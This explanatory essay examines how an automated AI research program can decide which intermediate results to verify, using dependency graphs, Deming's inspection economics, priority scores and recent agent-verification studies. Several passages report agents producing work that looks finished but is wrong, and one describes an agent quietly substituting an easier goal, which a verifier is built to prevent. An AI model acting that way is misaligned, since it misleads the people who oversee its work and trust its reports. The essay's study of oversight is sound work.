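# Deciding which intermediate results an automated research program must verify

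## Research that builds on its own unchecked results

An automated research program is a group of AI agents that propose, run and write up research, building on their own earlier outputs. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. Many of their outputs are intermediate results, meaning anything that later work relies on, such as a dataset, a metric, a lemma in a proof, a piece of code, a trained model or a finding. Human scientists also build on results they have not checked themselves. The main difference is that agents can produce results much faster than anyone can check them carefully. Checking everything might use most of a program's budget, so the program needs a policy for what to check, when, and how thoroughly.

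Choosing which results to verify matters a good deal in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Such research may end in an overall safety assessment, which combines many results into an estimate of whether an AI system is safe to deploy. If one of those results is wrong, the estimate may show no sign of the error.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

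OpenAI and Anthropic were part of the way to such a program by late 2026. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November study of how coding agents had changed the company's own research. *Research acceleration* grouped the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long each would take a person. For tasks of two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

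OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling since March may reflect better choices of task as well as better agents. More important here, the 46% success rate doesn't show how much of the other 54% is work that looks finished, goes into the shared codebase and is wrong. Such work is more harmful than a failure where the agent gives up or returns something visibly broken, which wastes some time but does little further harm.

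It is hard to check agents' results by reading them, because a researcher who reread a full day's output would have no time for anything else. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

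Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it's a looser measure than OpenAI's. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. That judgment is difficult for outsiders to examine because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

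### Results that rest on other results

A dependency graph is a diagram with a point for each result and an arrow from each result to every result it relies on. Following the arrows from a finding leads to all its upstream results, which are the ones it relies on directly or through other results. Its downstream results are the ones that rely on it, directly or indirectly.

Verification means any procedure that could show a result to be wrong, from rerunning its code to independent replication by another team. The word "could" is doing some work in that definition. A review that would pass a result whatever its faults is not verification, however long it takes. The catch rate of a check is the probability that it flags a result that is in fact wrong, so a check with a catch rate of 70% misses three wrong results in ten. (False alarms, where a check flags a correct result, are a separate matter.)

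Unverified depth is the length of the longest chain of unchecked results beneath a given result. If a finding relies on an unchecked trained model, and the model relies on an unchecked dataset, the finding has an unverified depth of two. If someone checks the dataset, the depth falls to one.

An error spreads through the graph against the direction of the arrows, from a result to the results that depend on it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal AI model and withdrew three a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A bug in a metric likewise affects every experiment that uses the metric and every conclusion drawn from those experiments. The later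 work may contain no mistake of its own, in which case rereading it will not reveal the error.

The mathematical case was mild, since the error came to light within a day and the company could identify the dependent papers. Researchers outside mathematics seldom write their dependencies down so clearly. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes how researchers have in mind something like a graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and the links between them, but lose much of that structure when they write it up as prose. A transitional phrase replaces a dependency, some assumptions go unstated because listing them would be tedious, and a limitation gets a paragraph near the end that isn't linked to the claims it qualifies. Everyone who checks the paper then has to rebuild the graph for themselves.

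Ma's remedy is the "blueprint", a record that stores claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items joined by labelled links such as "supports" or "contradicts". The author writes it once, which saves every later checker some work. Ma offers this as a position with a prototype, and human authors may well not bother to write blueprints. An automated program could do so more easily, because its agents could log what they use as they work. Such a log is a form of provenance, the record of which data, code, models and earlier results produced an output. It would still omit any assumption that an agent made without noticing.

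This worked example uses invented numbers and a research program with three unchecked results. Metric M measures how often a model misleads its user. Dataset D contains labelled conversations. Ablation X repeats an experiment with one component removed to test whether that component mattered.

| Result | Downstream results | Chance that it is wrong | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric M | 24 | 5% | 20 hours |
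| Dataset D | 6 | 10% | 5 hours |
| Ablation X | 0 | 20% | 1 hour |

No result is downstream of both M and D. We assume for now that checks have a 100% catch rate and no false alarms. If M is wrong, 24 results lose their support. Some may still be true, but the program no longer has good reason to believe any of the 24.

Checking all three takes 26 hours. A program with only 20 hours can check either M alone or both D and X, which would leave 14 hours for other work. X is the most likely to be wrong and the quickest to check, but nothing relies on it. An error in M would do the most damage, though M is probably correct.

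### Why released code is not a verified claim

If agents publish their code, anyone who doubts a result can rerun it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) examined how much material is available for such checks. The survey covered AI agents that carry out research, mostly in computing and machine learning. It screened 125 records, kept 35, and coded 26 from the full text, of which 24 were systems that run and two were studies or position papers.

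For each system one coder recorded seven things:

- the stages of research that it automates
- how autonomous it is
- how its developers evaluated the output
- what they released
- where humans step in
- how anyone checked that the findings were new
- whether the developers disclosed how they had selected the results they reported

Twenty of the 24 runnable systems (83%) came with code. Only nine (38%) came with random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or execution traces (logs of what an agent did at each step). Nine had a reported method of checking novelty, but 16 had a stated selection policy.

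The sample is small, so a few different systems would shift the percentages, but the gap between code and seeds looks fairly solid. A second coder labelled ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material, but only 50% for the level of autonomy. Leaving out the five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials raises the share with seeds or traces only to 42%. Ding and colleagues did not try to run any of the code, so an outsider could get the code working for at most 83% of the systems.

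Rerunning published code is only a partial check on a result. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, but a checker runs the agent's published code and gets a smaller effect. Without the random seed, the checker cannot easily tell whether the original number was due to luck, an error, or ordinary variation between runs. If the seed is available and the number comes out exactly as reported, the checker has learned only that this code produces this number. The number could still depend on a bug, a weak baseline (the method that the new one has to beat), or a metric that rewards models for sounding honest. It could also be the best of forty attempts, and rerunning the published one would not reveal the others.

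Going from the number to the claim takes a different kind of work. According to Ma, a checker typically has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the stated and unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the method suited the question, and keep track of the limitations. Code helps with parts of this work but does none of it by itself.

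Ma argues that AI has made results easy to produce without making them comparably easy to verify, and that better AI alone will not fix the imbalance. Part of the argument concerns paper mills and authors who profit from volume, and mostly does not apply within a single laboratory's program. The imbalance itself still applies, because a better research agent can produce many more results and even a better checking agent must go through them one at a time.

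Nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed fed their results back to decide what to do next. In seven of them, the next step depended on a signal from inside the system, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer. The developers of an eighth claimed a feedback loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only the ninth had an outside check within the loop. It was a materials-science platform from 2020 in which physical measurements determined the next experiment, and it predates agents built on language models. The survey found no newer system that independently tested its results before building on them.

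### Seven policies and what divides them

A program that wants to do better has at least seven policies to choose from, and it can combine them.

- Check every result before any other work uses it.
- Check the most reused results first, which in the example means starting with M.
- Label unproven assumptions and build on them openly, so that what follows is a conditional result, stated as true only if a named assumption holds.
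- Cap the unverified depth, so that agents may build on an unchecked result but not on a long chain of them.
- Audit results at random, so that no agent can predict which of its results will escape inspection.
- Accept only results that are cheap to check, for instance those that come with a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer without redoing the work.
- Let later use expose the errors, on the theory that a wrong result will sooner or later make something fail.

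Which of these looks best depends largely on a few questions of fact. One is how much time and computing a check takes. Checking everything is easy if each check takes minutes, but impractical if each takes a month of computing. The work also varies with how much of the original research the checker repeats. Another question is how many errors checkers miss. The 20 hours spent on M are much less useful if the check catches only half of all errors, and a second checker adds little if it misses the same ones. A third is what must be rechecked after a change, such as which of the 24 downstream results need another look if someone finds and repairs a fault in M.

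Finally, a program may not know how to check some claims about alignment, even if it has the time and money to do so. Some alignment research consists of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some researchers argue that the field already contains undetected errors.

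## The case for checking every result before it is used

Under the most cautious policy, no other work may use a result until it has passed a check. The main argument for this policy is that an error is easiest to fix while nothing depends on it. If a dataset is wrong but hasn't been used, the program only has to correct it. Once six experiments have used it, someone also has to work out which of them the error affected, rerun those, and revise any conclusions that other agents drew from them.

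The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), estimated what a missed error costs a trucking company. A driver signs for ten cartons but leaves one behind. Counting them at the door would take a moment. Once the truck has left, the company spends about $25 searching the loading platform or the truck, $15 sending a driver back and $10 holding the other nine cartons. If nobody finds the tenth, the customer can claim its value, which might be anywhere from $10 to more than $1,000.

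Checking every result also makes errors easier to trace. If an experiment gives an absurd result and its dataset and metric have already passed good checks, the fault is probably in the experiment itself. Without those checks, the fault could also be in any earlier step.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

These savings have to exceed the cost of the checks. Deming's all-or-none rule, from *Out of the Crisis*, compares the two for parts arriving at a factory. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the cost comparison behind the rule, and the same comparison applies to research if results replace parts. Let p be the probability that a result is wrong, C the cost of checking it, R the cost of replacing a wrong result, and L the extra loss if the program uses a wrong result before anyone notices the error.

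Let p be the probability that a result is wrong, C the resources needed to check it, R the resources needed to replace it, and L the resources lost by using it if it is wrong. On average, the program uses C + pR if it checks the result and p(L + R) if it doesn't. It has to replace a wrong result either way, so pR cancels, and checking uses fewer resources on average when pL > C.

The "all or none" part concerns a batch of similar results. If the program checks a fraction f of the batch, the expected loss per result is fC + (1 − f)pL + pR. This is linear in f, so it is lowest when the program checks either nothing or everything.

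In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. A faulty circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a set, but only 0.015% of circuits were faulty, so each test prevented less than half a cent of expected loss. Each set had 60 circuits, so the company wasted almost $18 per television. A department store, by contrast, saved money by inspecting every transaction. Each inspection cost 25 cents, and one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake that cost $500 to correct later, so each inspection prevented an expected loss of 50 cents.

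The same calculation applies to metric M, dataset D and ablation X from the earlier example. An error in M affects 25 results. This count includes M itself because people can act on a wrong result even if no other result relies on it. If the program loses 20 hours for each affected result, the total loss is 500 hours. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is 25 hours.

| Result | Results affected by an error | Expected loss at 20 hours each | Expected loss at 10 hours each | Time to check |
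|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric M | 25 | 25 hours | 12.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Dataset D | 7 | 14 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| Ablation X | 1 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |

At 20 hours of repair per affected result, all three are worth checking, because 26 hours of checks prevent an expected 43 hours of loss. At 10 hours, D and X are still worth checking but M is not, because the program would spend 20 hours to prevent an expected loss of 12.5. The break-even point for M is 16 hours per affected result. A modest change in repair time can therefore change whether checking everything is worthwhile, and a program may have only a rough estimate of that time. The rule also ignores limits on total checking time, so a program that doesn't have time for every worthwhile check must still rank them, for example by how much each result is reused.

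### When the rule's assumptions fail

The rule requires a known and stable error rate. Deming called a process "in statistical control" when it varies only randomly, and argued that without such control a manufacturer cannot rationally predict quality or cost. Manufacturing processes don't start out in statistical control; workers have to find and remove the special causes of variation one by one.

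Research agents are unlikely to stay in such a state for long. Developers keep replacing the models, and error rates vary with the kind of work, as OpenAI's widely varying success rates suggest. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes how factories accept parts from trusted suppliers without inspection, but inspect every part from a new or untrusted supplier until quality improves. A research program could likewise check every result from a new model, or on a new kind of task, until it has a record of errors to estimate p from. That seems to me the best argument for checking everything, though it only justifies doing so for a while. Some checking has to continue even after that, because "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the process is stable, as SPC for Excel warns.

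The rule also assumes a perfect check. If the check catches only a fraction c of errors, it prevents an expected loss of pcL. At 20 hours per affected result, M is then worth checking only if the catch rate is above 80%, while the threshold is about 36% for D and 25% for X. With a perfect catch rate, checking M saves a net five hours. But if the check also flags correct metrics 10% of the time, and each false alarm takes 60 hours to resolve, false alarms take an expected 5.7 hours, which is more than the net saving.

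A further assumption is that errors in different items are independent. If one agent built 50 datasets with the same script, an error in one makes errors in the others more likely. The program can then do better than checking all or none of them by checking a few and using what it finds to decide how to handle the rest.

Finally, Deming assumed that a factory tests its finished product and that every defective part makes the product fail, so L is the cost of repair. Research may have no such final test, so an error in M could survive into an overall safety assessment and contribute to the release of an unsafe system. That loss is hard to express in hours. Deming himself had doubts about pricing everything, and suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. Defenders of checking everything can fairly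 say that the example understates L. But if L is large enough, every check is worthwhile, however long it takes, and the rule no longer helps anyone choose which results to check.

### Where to put the checks

Deming's rule covers a single inspection point. Operations researchers have studied lines with many such points since *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) modelled production as a series of stages with a possible inspection after each. Lindsay and Bishop assumed that inspectors never make mistakes, each stage has a constant defect rate, and the factory scraps whatever fails. They proved that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an "extreme point" of the possible plans, so a planner need only consider a small subset of them. Dynamic programming, which solves a problem stage by stage and reuses the answers, finds the cheapest plan. *Shortest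 Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort on a Production Line* (White, 1969) recast the problem as finding the shortest route through a network, including the case where inspection effort is limited.

Tzvi Raz surveyed this work in 1986, and Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing*, covered the two decades that followed. They describe a trade-off between early and late inspection. Inspecting partly made products can cost considerably more than inspecting only finished ones, but the factory can scrap faulty products early, before spending much on them, and can more easily trace where the faults arose, which is hard to tell from a finished product.

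In research, a check is probably most useful just before a long step. Suppose a dataset has a 10% chance of being wrong and the next step is a training run that takes 100 hours of computing. Checking the dataset first avoids wasting ten hours on average. If the next step is a plot that takes an hour to make, the same check avoids wasting only six minutes on average.

The case for early checks is stronger in research than in manufacturing because one check can cover every use of a result. A factory that fits a circuit into 24 televisions needs 24 inspections to check every circuit, while a program that uses one metric in 24 experiments has to check it only once. Most of the factory models don't allow for this. Of the 58 inspection studies that Mandroli and colleagues classified, only ten cover anything more complicated than a single sequence of stages.

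Of the 58 models, 32 also make the optimistic assumption that inspection is free of error. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, dropped that assumption. They found that the best policy at a stage usually still has one region where the factory inspects and one where it doesn't, but not always. An exception could arise in research when a result is very likely to be wrong, because redoing it may be better than running an unreliable check on it.

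### Agents that check each step

Several agent systems now routinely check intermediate steps. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a planning model splits a task into subtasks, records which depend on which, and writes pass criteria for each before the work begins. The criteria are short Python tests or, where code cannot judge the output, written instructions for a checking model. An output must meet all of them. By default, if an agent fails three times, the planner writes a new plan.

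With GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini doing the work, the system solved 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, against 28.4% for a similar system without checks. On olympiad mathematics problems, it solved 41.2%, against 21.4%. The checks added roughly a tenth of a cent per task. But GPT-4.1 alone solved 40.8% of the same olympiad problems, so the checks mainly allowed a cheap model to match a stronger one. The results also depended on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 planning, the system solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, against 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 planning, it answered 64.6% of a set of questions about news articles, against 84.4% for Sonnet alone.

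*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a solution into an ordered list of key claims, checks each in turn, with mathematical software where needed, and stops at the first failure. Later claims may depend on the faulty one, so checking them could obscure the source of the error. Another agent then redoes the solution from that point. Zou and colleagues also prove that if the claims cover everything the answer needs and every check is reliable, an answer that passes all the checks is correct.

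A step-by-step checking system raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8% across four models, each tested on 170 competition problems. The best rival method, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its whole answer, reached 50.3%. The system corrected 152 wrong answers and made five right answers wrong. On one of the models, however, it used about 89,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per problem, against 36,000 for the rival. When both methods had 40,000 additional tokens, the rival was more accurate, at 59.4% to 54.7%, and the step-by-step system overtook it only at about 61,000. A program that can use few tokens on each result might do better with a general review of the whole answer.

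Of these systems, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a dependency graph. It represents an agent's work as a graph of claims, in which an intermediate claim can have no better status than its weakest premise. A claim that passes its own check still counts as refuted if it relies on a refuted one. The system judges the final outcome separately, against requirements that a model draws up without seeing the agent's account of its work. This prevents the agent from quietly substituting an easier goal.

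Sun and colleagues ran the same agent with and without these checks:

| Tasks | Solved without checks | Solved with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Command-line work | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The agent ran each task only once per condition, and it succeeded on six of the command-line tasks only without the checks, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. The checks also made runs take about ten times as long.

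All three studies used tasks with known answers, which makes accuracy easy to measure but favours tasks that are easy to check. On the other hand, none measured what happens when later projects reuse a wrong result, which is where gates should save the most.

### Delay, false rejections and weak gates

Waiting for checks can be a greater burden than performing them. If five results depend on one another in sequence and each check takes five hours, the checks delay use of the last result by 25 hours, even if they are free. Defenders can point out that Sun and colleagues check intermediate claims in the background while the agent continues, and report any refutation the next time the agent contacts the verifier. This saves time, but the agent is then building on unchecked claims, which the policy was meant to prevent.

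Strict checks also reject good work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, a chain of 20 correct results has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection. Sun and colleagues' system rejected a correct video-processing program for importing a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed. Defenders of strict checking would answer that a second look can usually rescue a good result, while a bad result that passes will spread to later work. Zou and colleagues' system made five correct answers wrong, under 2% of those that were right to begin with, so false rejections need not do much harm.

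Another objection is that inspection does not stop the same errors from recurring. Deming tells of a shoe manufacturer whose operators spent much of their time rethreading sewing machines. The owner blamed the operators, but the trouble affected every machine, and the cause was cheap thread. Similarly, if every agent in a program copies the same faulty template, a gate can keep rejecting their results without anyone repairing the template. A gate at each step does at least produce a record of where failures cluster, which is useful if someone reads it.

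The most serious objection is that a weak gate gives false assurance. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, only about 70% of the answers that eventually passed every check were correct. One problem was to find all the remainders that a formula can produce. The checker tried the whole numbers from 1 to 50, found that the answer omitted some remainders, and returned it for correction. It then tested the revised answer on the same 50 numbers and passed it, although 51 gives a remainder that was still missing. If a program records such answers as verified, their unverified depth falls to zero even though about 30% of them are wrong.

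A generic check can be worse still. When Xu and colleagues replaced the tailored criteria with a general-purpose checking model, it passed wrong answers on 71.6% of the hard programming tasks. The system solved the other 28.4%, so the checker seems to have stopped no wrong answers. Tailored criteria reduced false passes to 23.0% but raised false rejections from zero to 21.6%. Even the tailored criteria passed wrong answers on 55.4% of the olympiad problems.

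Defenders reply that these are reasons to build better gates. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent had written fast code for finding the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the matching eigenvector. The code received full marks on the benchmark's correctness tests, which tried only one random matrix of each size. The new verifier tried 4,083 arrays and found a two-by-two matrix for which the code returned a wrong eigenvector. A stronger checking model also corrected some, but not all, of the system's own mistakes. Both the weaker and the stronger model approved a faulty database recovery after comparing it with the database that the agent itself had repaired.

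## The case for checking the most reused results first

An error does the least damage in a result that little else relies on. When a program doesn't have time to check every result, this policy therefore starts with the ones that the most later work relies on.

Reuse can vary more than the other factors that affect which results to check first. The chance that a result is wrong can't exceed 100%, but any number of later results can rely on it. A program's standard evaluation code might support thousands of results while most of its ablations support none. If the code and the ablations are about equally likely to be wrong and take about as long to check, ranking them by reuse is the best the program can do. In the running example, though, metric M takes 20 times as long to check as ablation X, so reuse alone is a poor guide.

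### A score for each check

A check averts an expected loss of pcL, where p is again the probability that the result is wrong, c the catch rate and L the loss from using a wrong result. Dividing by the cost of the check, C, gives a priority score:

priority score = pcL / C

If L and C are both in hours, a check is worth doing when its score exceeds 1, which is Deming's rule with the catch rate added. A program that is short of time also needs to decide which worthwhile checks to do first. To rank them, it can measure L as the number of affected results instead of estimating how long each repair would take. As before, this number includes the faulty result itself, and we assume that checks catch every error.

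| Result | Results affected by an error | Chance that it is wrong | Expected losses averted | Time to check | Score per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric M | 25 | 5% | 1.25 | 20 hours | 0.0625 |
| Dataset D | 7 | 10% | 0.70 | 5 hours | 0.14 |
| Ablation X | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 1 hour | 0.20 |

X has the highest score and M the lowest, the reverse of the ranking by reuse. An hour spent checking X reduces expected loss about three times as much as an hour spent checking M. M would have to affect 80 results instead of 25 to score as high as X.

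Counting affected results treats them all as equally important, which they may not be. No other result relies on X, but if a company uses X to decide whether to release a system, an error in it could matter more than 25 errors in exploratory work. A program can allow for this by giving more important results more weight in L.

### Fitting checks into a fixed budget

With 10 hours, the program can check D and X but not M. With 20 hours, a program that checks the highest-scoring results first would check X and then D, which takes six hours and averts 0.9 expected losses. The remaining 14 hours are too few to check M. Checking only M would have averted 1.25 expected losses.

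This is a knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag of limited size with items of different sizes and values. A greedy ranking takes the items with the most value per unit of size first, but it can fail because the items can't be divided. If 14 hours of work on M would catch 70% of the errors that a full check catches, the program could check X and D and spend the rest of its time on M, averting about 1.78 expected losses in total.

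When checks can't be done in part, a standard remedy is to compare the greedy selection with the single most valuable check that fits, and take whichever averts more. This always averts at least half as much as the best possible selection. In the example it picks M, which is the best selection for 20 hours. A program with only a few candidates can compare every combination.

The choice between checking M and checking D and X depends on how else the program could use the extra 14 hours that M takes. Checking M averts 0.35 more expected losses, which works out to 40 extra hours for each additional loss averted. If agents could spend those hours on research, the program should check D and X unless each affected result would take more than 40 hours to fix. If the hours come from a reviewer who only checks results, the program should check M, but the check must catch more than 72% of errors to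 avert more losses than perfect checks of D and X.

### When results share downstream work

The example assumes that no result depends on both M and D. Suppose instead that a finding does, and that M and D each have an independent 50% chance of being wrong. The finding then has only a 25% chance of sound support. Checking M, and repairing it if necessary, raises this to 50%. Checking D as well raises it to 100%, so the second check adds twice as much as the first. A ranking that scores each check as if it were the only one would undervalue checking both.

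The opposite happens if either M or D alone is enough to support the finding. The finding then has sound support 75% of the time. Checking and repairing either one raises this to 100%, so checking the other adds no further support for the finding.

With the example's lower error rates, the effect is small. If all six results downstream of D also relied on M, checking D would avert 0.67 expected losses with M unchecked and 0.70 with M checked. The outcome of checking M could matter much more. If M turned out to be wrong beyond repair and the program abandoned those six results, an error in D would affect only D itself instead of seven results. The program should therefore recalculate its scores after each check.

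### Replication value in psychology

In psychology, too, far more published findings could benefit from replication than anyone can afford to repeat. In 2016 the Dutch research funder NWO set aside three million euros for replication studies, and it could fund only about 10% of the proposals each year.

*Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) proposes choosing studies by their "replication value", V × U, where V is the value of knowing whether a claim is true and U is the current uncertainty about it, measured from 0 to 1. Before a replication, the claim has an expected usefulness of V(1 − U). Removing all the uncertainty would raise this to V, so the most a replication can add is VU.

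Replication value and the priority score treat probable errors differently. U is highest when a claim is as likely to be true as false and falls to zero as people become certain either way, whereas the priority score keeps rising as an error becomes more likely. Replication value is the better guide for very doubtful results, because a program can stop using a result that is 95% likely to be wrong without checking it first. The priority score suits results that the program would otherwise go on using.

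Isager and colleagues also consider cost. If a laboratory can afford to repeat either one expensive study or two cheaper ones, and all three have equal replication value, it should repeat the two cheaper ones. They add that repeating a badly designed study may resolve little, because the replication would have the same flaws. Such a replication has a low catch rate in the priority score, however carefully the laboratory performs it.

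Replicators already seem to consider value and uncertainty when they choose studies. A review of 85 replication reports found 68 that explained the choice of study. Of these, 52 mentioned the importance of the topic and 51 mentioned doubt about the existing evidence. Only four mentioned low cost or feasibility, but cost probably influenced many more, since people rarely begin a study they can't afford.

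Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025) turned the idea into a formula in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*. They estimate value by a paper's average citations per year and uncertainty by 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, and multiply the two. A study with 25 participants and ten citations a year scores 2, while one with 400 participants and the same citations scores 0.5. Researchers are meant to rank all their candidates with the formula, then examine the highest-scoring ones in detail before choosing which to replicate.

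A first test compared 167 psychology studies that other researchers had chosen to replicate with 4,071 studies taken from meta-analyses. The median score was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the meta-analysis studies. This suggests that researchers already tend to choose small, well-cited studies to replicate, but it isn't evidence that they should. The citation counts also date from 2020, after the replications, so well-known replications may have raised the counts for the original studies.

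*Thinking beyond RVCN* (Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij, 2025) compared the formula's scores with earlier replication recommendations based on statistical evidence and a close reading of each study. In one set of 57 findings, the eight recommended for replication had an average score of 0.48, against 1.38 for the rest. In a second set, the recommended findings scored slightly higher, at 0.61 against 0.53. Filtering by the formula could therefore have discarded studies that a careful reader would have picked. Nobody knows which replications would have been most useful, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is better.

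### Automated systems that ration their checks

Several AI systems from 2026 decide where to use a limited number of checks. They work on steps or answers to questions with known solutions, a much easier setting than a research program, but their designs address different terms of the priority score.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to start with checks that require almost none. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that solves mathematics problems one step at a time and treats calls to a checking model as the main demand on computation. Fixed rules first reject any proposed step that is malformed or contradicts a known constraint. A learned score then ranks the remaining steps, and the system sends only the most promising to the checking model. It allows more checks where the scores vary widely, which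 Qu takes as a sign of uncertainty.

On 500 competition problems, the system solved 55.2% with an average of 44.8 checks per problem. Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions after each step, solved 51.8% with 64 checks. Removing parts of the system showed where the gains came from:

| Version | Checks per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
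| Add the fixed rules | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Add part of the ranking | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full system | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The fixed rules saved only six checks per problem, but they needed no calls to the checking model. A research program can use similar rules, such as confirming that a dataset has no duplicate rows before anyone spends five hours on it.

A program may also have several checkers for the same result, some of which use more of its budget than others. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how to certify as many answers as possible within a fixed budget when each answer must pass several kinds of check, whose verdicts can be noisy. Their method estimates how much of the budget each answer would need and concentrates on the answers that need the least. Within an answer, it favours the kind of check that is furthest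 from having enough evidence. They prove that, as the permitted chance of a wrong certificate approaches zero, no equally reliable method can certify more answers, except at borderline budgets. The proof assumes normally distributed noise.

The experiment tested the method on 100 school mathematics questions. The basic check only confirmed that a solution contained a readable final answer. The medium check had a model solve the question again and compared the answers, and the expert check did this five times and used the majority answer. A rival method that spread its budget evenly certified almost nothing when the budget was small, because it left few answers with enough evidence to pass.

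Certifying the most results is a different goal from averting the most loss. Under the first goal, a program with 20 hours would certify two results, D and X, instead of only M. A manager who judged the program by the percentage of its results that it had checked would encourage the same choice.

Checks can also help a program estimate p. In *JOVE* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a planning model divides a question into a graph of subtasks. The system then chooses which of eight models should do each subtask and which outputs to check. A check comes too late to correct the current answer, but it helps the system learn which models are reliable at which kinds of work. JOVE checks an output when the expected information is worth more than the check costs. The expected information is highest where the system has checked little similar work.

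JOVE averaged 49.5% accuracy across four sets of questions. Asking a single model to reason step by step gave 49.8%, but cost about 3.7 times as much. Some of the saving came from choosing cheaper models, so the cost difference doesn't measure the benefit of the checks alone. A separate experiment on science questions varied the weight the system gave to information. Accuracy was relatively low when the system checked very little, and fell again when it checked a lot, possibly because less money remained for answering the questions.

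Zhang and colleagues give every subtask in a graph equal weight, however many others rely on it. But JOVE illustrates how checking one of an agent's datasets provides evidence about the rest, a benefit that the priority score omits. A new program may therefore do well to check some unimportant results to learn its error rates.

### Passing doubt through the graph

A result can also be doubtful because something it depends on is doubtful. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a research paper into a graph of claims, methods and evidence, and has AI agents rate each item using web sources. The system then multiplies each item's own quality by the weakest support it receives from the items it directly depends on. The support from each of those items is its trust score multiplied by the strength of the link.

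Suppose a conclusion has a quality of 0.9 and relies on two results with trust scores of 0.8 and 0.5, through links of strength 0.9. The results provide support of 0.72 and 0.45, and the conclusion's trust score is its quality times the weaker support, 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. If a check raised the weaker result's score to 0.8, the conclusion's score would rise to about 0.65. Raising only the stronger result's score, even to 1, would not change the conclusion's score. Under this rule, a program should look for the weakest result that its most important conclusions rely on, which isn't necessarily the most reused.

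Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tested the system on 104 papers already roughly labeled good, neutral or bad. After tuning, it scored a good paper above a bad one about 76% of the time, but they tuned it on the same papers, so it might do worse on new ones. The result is also little evidence for or against the weakest-link rule, because by default an upstream item with no trust at all weakens a link by only about 8% in the calculation of the paper's overall score. The system doesn't yet choose what to check next, which they leave to future work.

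### Predicting and measuring reuse

Ranking results by current reuse would put a new result last, because no other results depend on it yet, even though this is when an error would be easiest to fix. Defenders of the policy can reply that the program should rank results by expected reuse. An automated program has some advantage in doing this, because its planning agents can list the experiments that will use a dataset before any of them starts. When plans are vague, the program can postpone the check until reuse reaches a set level. If each affected result would take 20 hours to fix, checking M breaks even at 20 affected results, but waiting until then would let an error reach 19 other results before anyone looked for it.

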